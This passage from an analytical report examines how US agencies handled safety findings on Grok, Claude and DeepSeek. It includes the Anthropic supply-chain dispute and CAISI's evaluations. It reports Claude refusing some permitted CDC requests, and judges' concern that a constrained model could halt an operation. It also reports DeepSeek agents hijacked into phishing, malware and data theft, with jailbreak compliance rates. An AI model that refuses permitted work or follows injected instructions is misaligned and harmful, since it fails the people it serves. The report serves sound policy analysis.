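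Outsiders can't easily judge how much risk the Pentagon accepted. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it whether it had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys, and whether it had required fixes for the problems GSA and the NSA had found. Warren (2026) also wrote that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given about security. Neither GSA nor the NSA has published its findings, so outsiders don't know how often Grok failed, in which version, or whether filters would have caught the failures. The NSA's review was more than a year old and predated Grok 4.

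Grok has since become more widely available. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, on August 31, 2026. About 3 million military and civilian staff can use the platform, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

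Graham (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, but that figure covers every model on the platform, so it doesn't show how much Grok is used. The number of agencies that accept the 42-cent offer would not show much about use either, since an agency can accept it without expecting to use Grok.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest account of the second case is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorized Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified work. Throughout this time,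 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (attacks the AI carries out without human control). The Pentagon did not describe the policy as a security risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

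Anthropic based its argument on what Claude could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This is a form of conditional approval in which the vendor, rather than the buyer, would set the conditions.

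The Pentagon was worried about depending on a company that could refuse its requests. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because no commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack. Michael also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a war, or that the model's behaviour might deteriorate as the company introduced new data.

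Two incidents had added to the distrust. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that its version of Claude refused some requests. Anthropic replied that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also reportedly questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

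Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be unlikely to force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply the military.

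On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk is dated March 2, three days later. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

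Other agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi the same day because of a social media post, whereas Grok had been kept off the platform because of test results. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude, and the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one of its partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model.

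### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company challenged one designation in California and the other in the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. She held that it covers hidden attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which was based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin found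 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) adds that he considered it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's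 political views.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The rulings differ partly because the laws do, but the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin treated the refusals at the health agency as a problem the company had resolved, in one version of the model. The D.C. majority treated refusals as evidence of what might happen in a war. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks apply to every foundation model, including Grok, so they can't explain why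 the Pentagon excluded only one.

The Pentagon could have tested for the failure that most concerned the appeals court by running Claude on the intended military tasks, counting the refusals, and doing the same with Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why its existing tests would miss hidden biases or a deterioration in the model. But a test can't show how a company will behave in a future disagreement, and a military buyer is entitled to care about that. A buyer who doesn't like a supplier's terms ordinarily buys from another. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its vendors.

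The supply chain label did much more than that. One explanation, which Lin accepted, is that the Pentagon wanted to punish a critic. Another is that it wanted to show other vendors what would happen if they refused its terms. It may also have sincerely believed that it could not trust Anthropic, but its later conduct counts against this. In April, news reports cited in the ruling said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

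Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic, while the D.C. ruling left the other Pentagon designation in force. A civilian agency can therefore consider a model that the military has excluded from its own procurements, though both have the same test results. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

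### Chinese open-weight models

The US government has published far more about the risks of Chinese models than about Grok or Claude. In September 2025 CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI, released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, and the American models included OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4.

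The largest differences were in security. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole data. In tests of jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

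The 94% and 8% rates are more useful to a buyer than the "12 times" ratio, because the ratio doesn't show how often either model fails. A model 12 times as vulnerable as an American model would follow 12% of hidden instructions if the American model followed 1%, and 60% if it followed 5%. A company whose agent reads 100 poisoned emails a year would expect 12 hijackings in the first case and 60 in the second, and might find both numbers too high.

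CAISI also tested performance and cost, and NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Demirer and colleagues found a large discount for open-weight models, but they compared prices per token. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs more of them to finish a task, so a buyer should compare the cost of completed work.

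CAISI had an incentive to choose tests that favor American models. Its role includes advancing American leadership in AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This incentive is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94% versus 8%, but it might have affected which benchmarks CAISI ran and which differences it emphasized.

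CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST says it ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to rule out set-up mistakes. Buyers comparing hosted copies of an open-weight model could also check whether each copy reproduces the developer's score. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones in capability by about eight months, but the estimate does not cover whether V4 is harder to hijack. In a separate post on agent hijacking, NIST notes only that its earlier evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones.

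### Bans on the app and use of the weights

Several governments restricted DeepSeek about eight months before CAISI published its results. Italy's privacy regulator acted against its app on January 30, 2025, Texas banned it from state devices the next day, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on February 4. The stated reasons were mainly data protection, security and exposure to the Chinese government. CAISI's results can't have caused these restrictions, though they may have made them easier to defend.

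The bans mostly addressed the risk of sending data to China, which is different from the risks CAISI measured. DeepSeek's app sends users' text to a company in China. People who download the weights and run them on their own machines avoid this, but the model is still easy to hijack. Microsoft has treated the app and the model separately. It added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud catalogue in January 2025, and its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that May that Microsoft employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app.

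Businesses have continued to use Chinese models. Amazon sells access to Alibaba's Qwen. By June 2026, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled most of the classifiable traffic on OpenRouter. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen and called it good, fast and cheap. Digital Watch reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

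None of this shows that businesses knew of CAISI's findings and dismissed them. Downloads rose before the findings came out. CAISI had tested DeepSeek, not Qwen, and Airbnb may well have tested Qwen on its own work or added safeguards. A download also isn't a purchase, since one engineer can download a model many times and never use it with a customer.

The official restrictions appear to follow national origin rather than test results. A government that acted on hijacking rates would apply the same limit to American models. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers succeeded more often against Nvidia's Nemotron, which is American, than against Moonshot's Kimi, which is Chinese, yet a rule based on origin would exclude Kimi and admit Nemotron. GSA's contract clause limits foreign control but sets no maximum hijacking rate.

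A model's country of origin can still matter, because a developer under government pressure might hide a behaviour that tests would miss, or stop providing updates during a crisis. These are good reasons for a defence ministry to refuse a model that scores well, but weaker ones for a small company that would run the model on its own machines to sort product reviews. CAISI's figures are useful to both because they describe failures that could affect either one even if China did nothing hostile.

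A researcher could separate the two effects by finding organizations that run open-weight models themselves and comparing how they treat a Chinese and an American model with similar hijacking rates, quality and cost. If they reject only the Chinese model, its origin is the more likely reason.

### What happened to the warnings

| Case | What officials knew about the model | What they restricted | What remained possible |
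|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Reported safety and security failures | Access through USAi | Purchase for 42 cents, classified military use |
| Claude | No security risk beyond that of other such models, but some refusals | Military procurement and, for a time, all federal use | Civilian federal use after the San Francisco ruling |
| DeepSeek | Published hijacking and jailbreaking rates | The app on many government devices, before CAISI's results | Downloads and private cloud services |

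The evidence about Grok had the most effect where the people who held it also controlled access. GSA's safety team could keep a model off USAi, and apparently did so for at least six months. It had no such control over GSA's agreement with xAI or over the Pentagon. Johnson's team at the Pentagon could write memos but, as far as is known, could not stop the deployment. Reviewers in the cities that Johnson, Silva and colleagues studied had the same difficulty when their advice was optional. An organization that wants a safety finding to limit use of a model should therefore apply it to every way staff can get the model, including pilots and pre-negotiated contracts.

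Claude's exclusion shows that a buyer can cite risk as its reason for rejecting a model without any test result that sets the model apart from its competitors. Vendor risk is a legitimate reason to reject a supplier, and the Pentagon had at least an arguable case that Anthropic's terms were unacceptable. But the supply chain label does not mean that Claude failed a security test. A private buyer should ask what evidence such a label is based on before relying on it.

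Within a single week, the same administration admitted xAI's model, which several of its own agencies had warned about, and excluded Anthropic's, which the NSA had judged free of some of the same concerns. Willingness to accept the government's contract terms predicts both decisions better than the reported safety findings do. So does political favour, but the two explanations are hard to separate because xAI both accepted the terms and had political favour. OpenAI's case partly tests these explanations. The company told staff that it was seeking classified work with the same guardrails as Anthropic, then announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei dismissed the safety provisions in that agreement as "safety theater", and outsiders can't tell how much the two companies' terms differed without seeing the full contract.

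### How far three cases can be generalized

These cases are a poor guide to how often buyers ignore safety findings. They are public because people disputed the purchases, and disputes are rare when buyers heed a warning. If an organization's reviewers quietly rejected 100 models and managers overruled them on two others, those two would be much more likely to reach a newspaper. Even in Grok's case, the public learned only through a leak that the NSA's review had deterred parts of the Pentagon from using the model, and nobody has counted how many other offices decided against it.

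The buyers were also unusual. Two of the cases involve one government over about two years, whose president took a personal interest in both vendors. Courts give the military more latitude on security than they would give a hospital or a bank, and few vendors have a leader as politically prominent as Musk. Habit and price are more likely than a dispute over autonomous weapons to influence a company's choice of office assistant.

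The cases show that a large buyer with its own testers can know of serious findings and buy anyway, and can exclude a model that its testers have cleared. Neither decision came from ignorance, so more information alone would not have prevented them. What the cases show about the routes by which models enter an organization probably applies most widely, because ordinary organizations also have several routes and rarely put the same reviewer in charge of all of them.

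Routine records would provide a better sample. The Energy Department's inventory listed a pilot that was under way before testing was finished, and other federal agencies publish inventories too. Researchers could use them to count how often agencies start using a model before its tests are complete. To learn how often a bad result stops a purchase, they would also need records of the models that agencies considered and rejected, which inventories of AI in use leave out.
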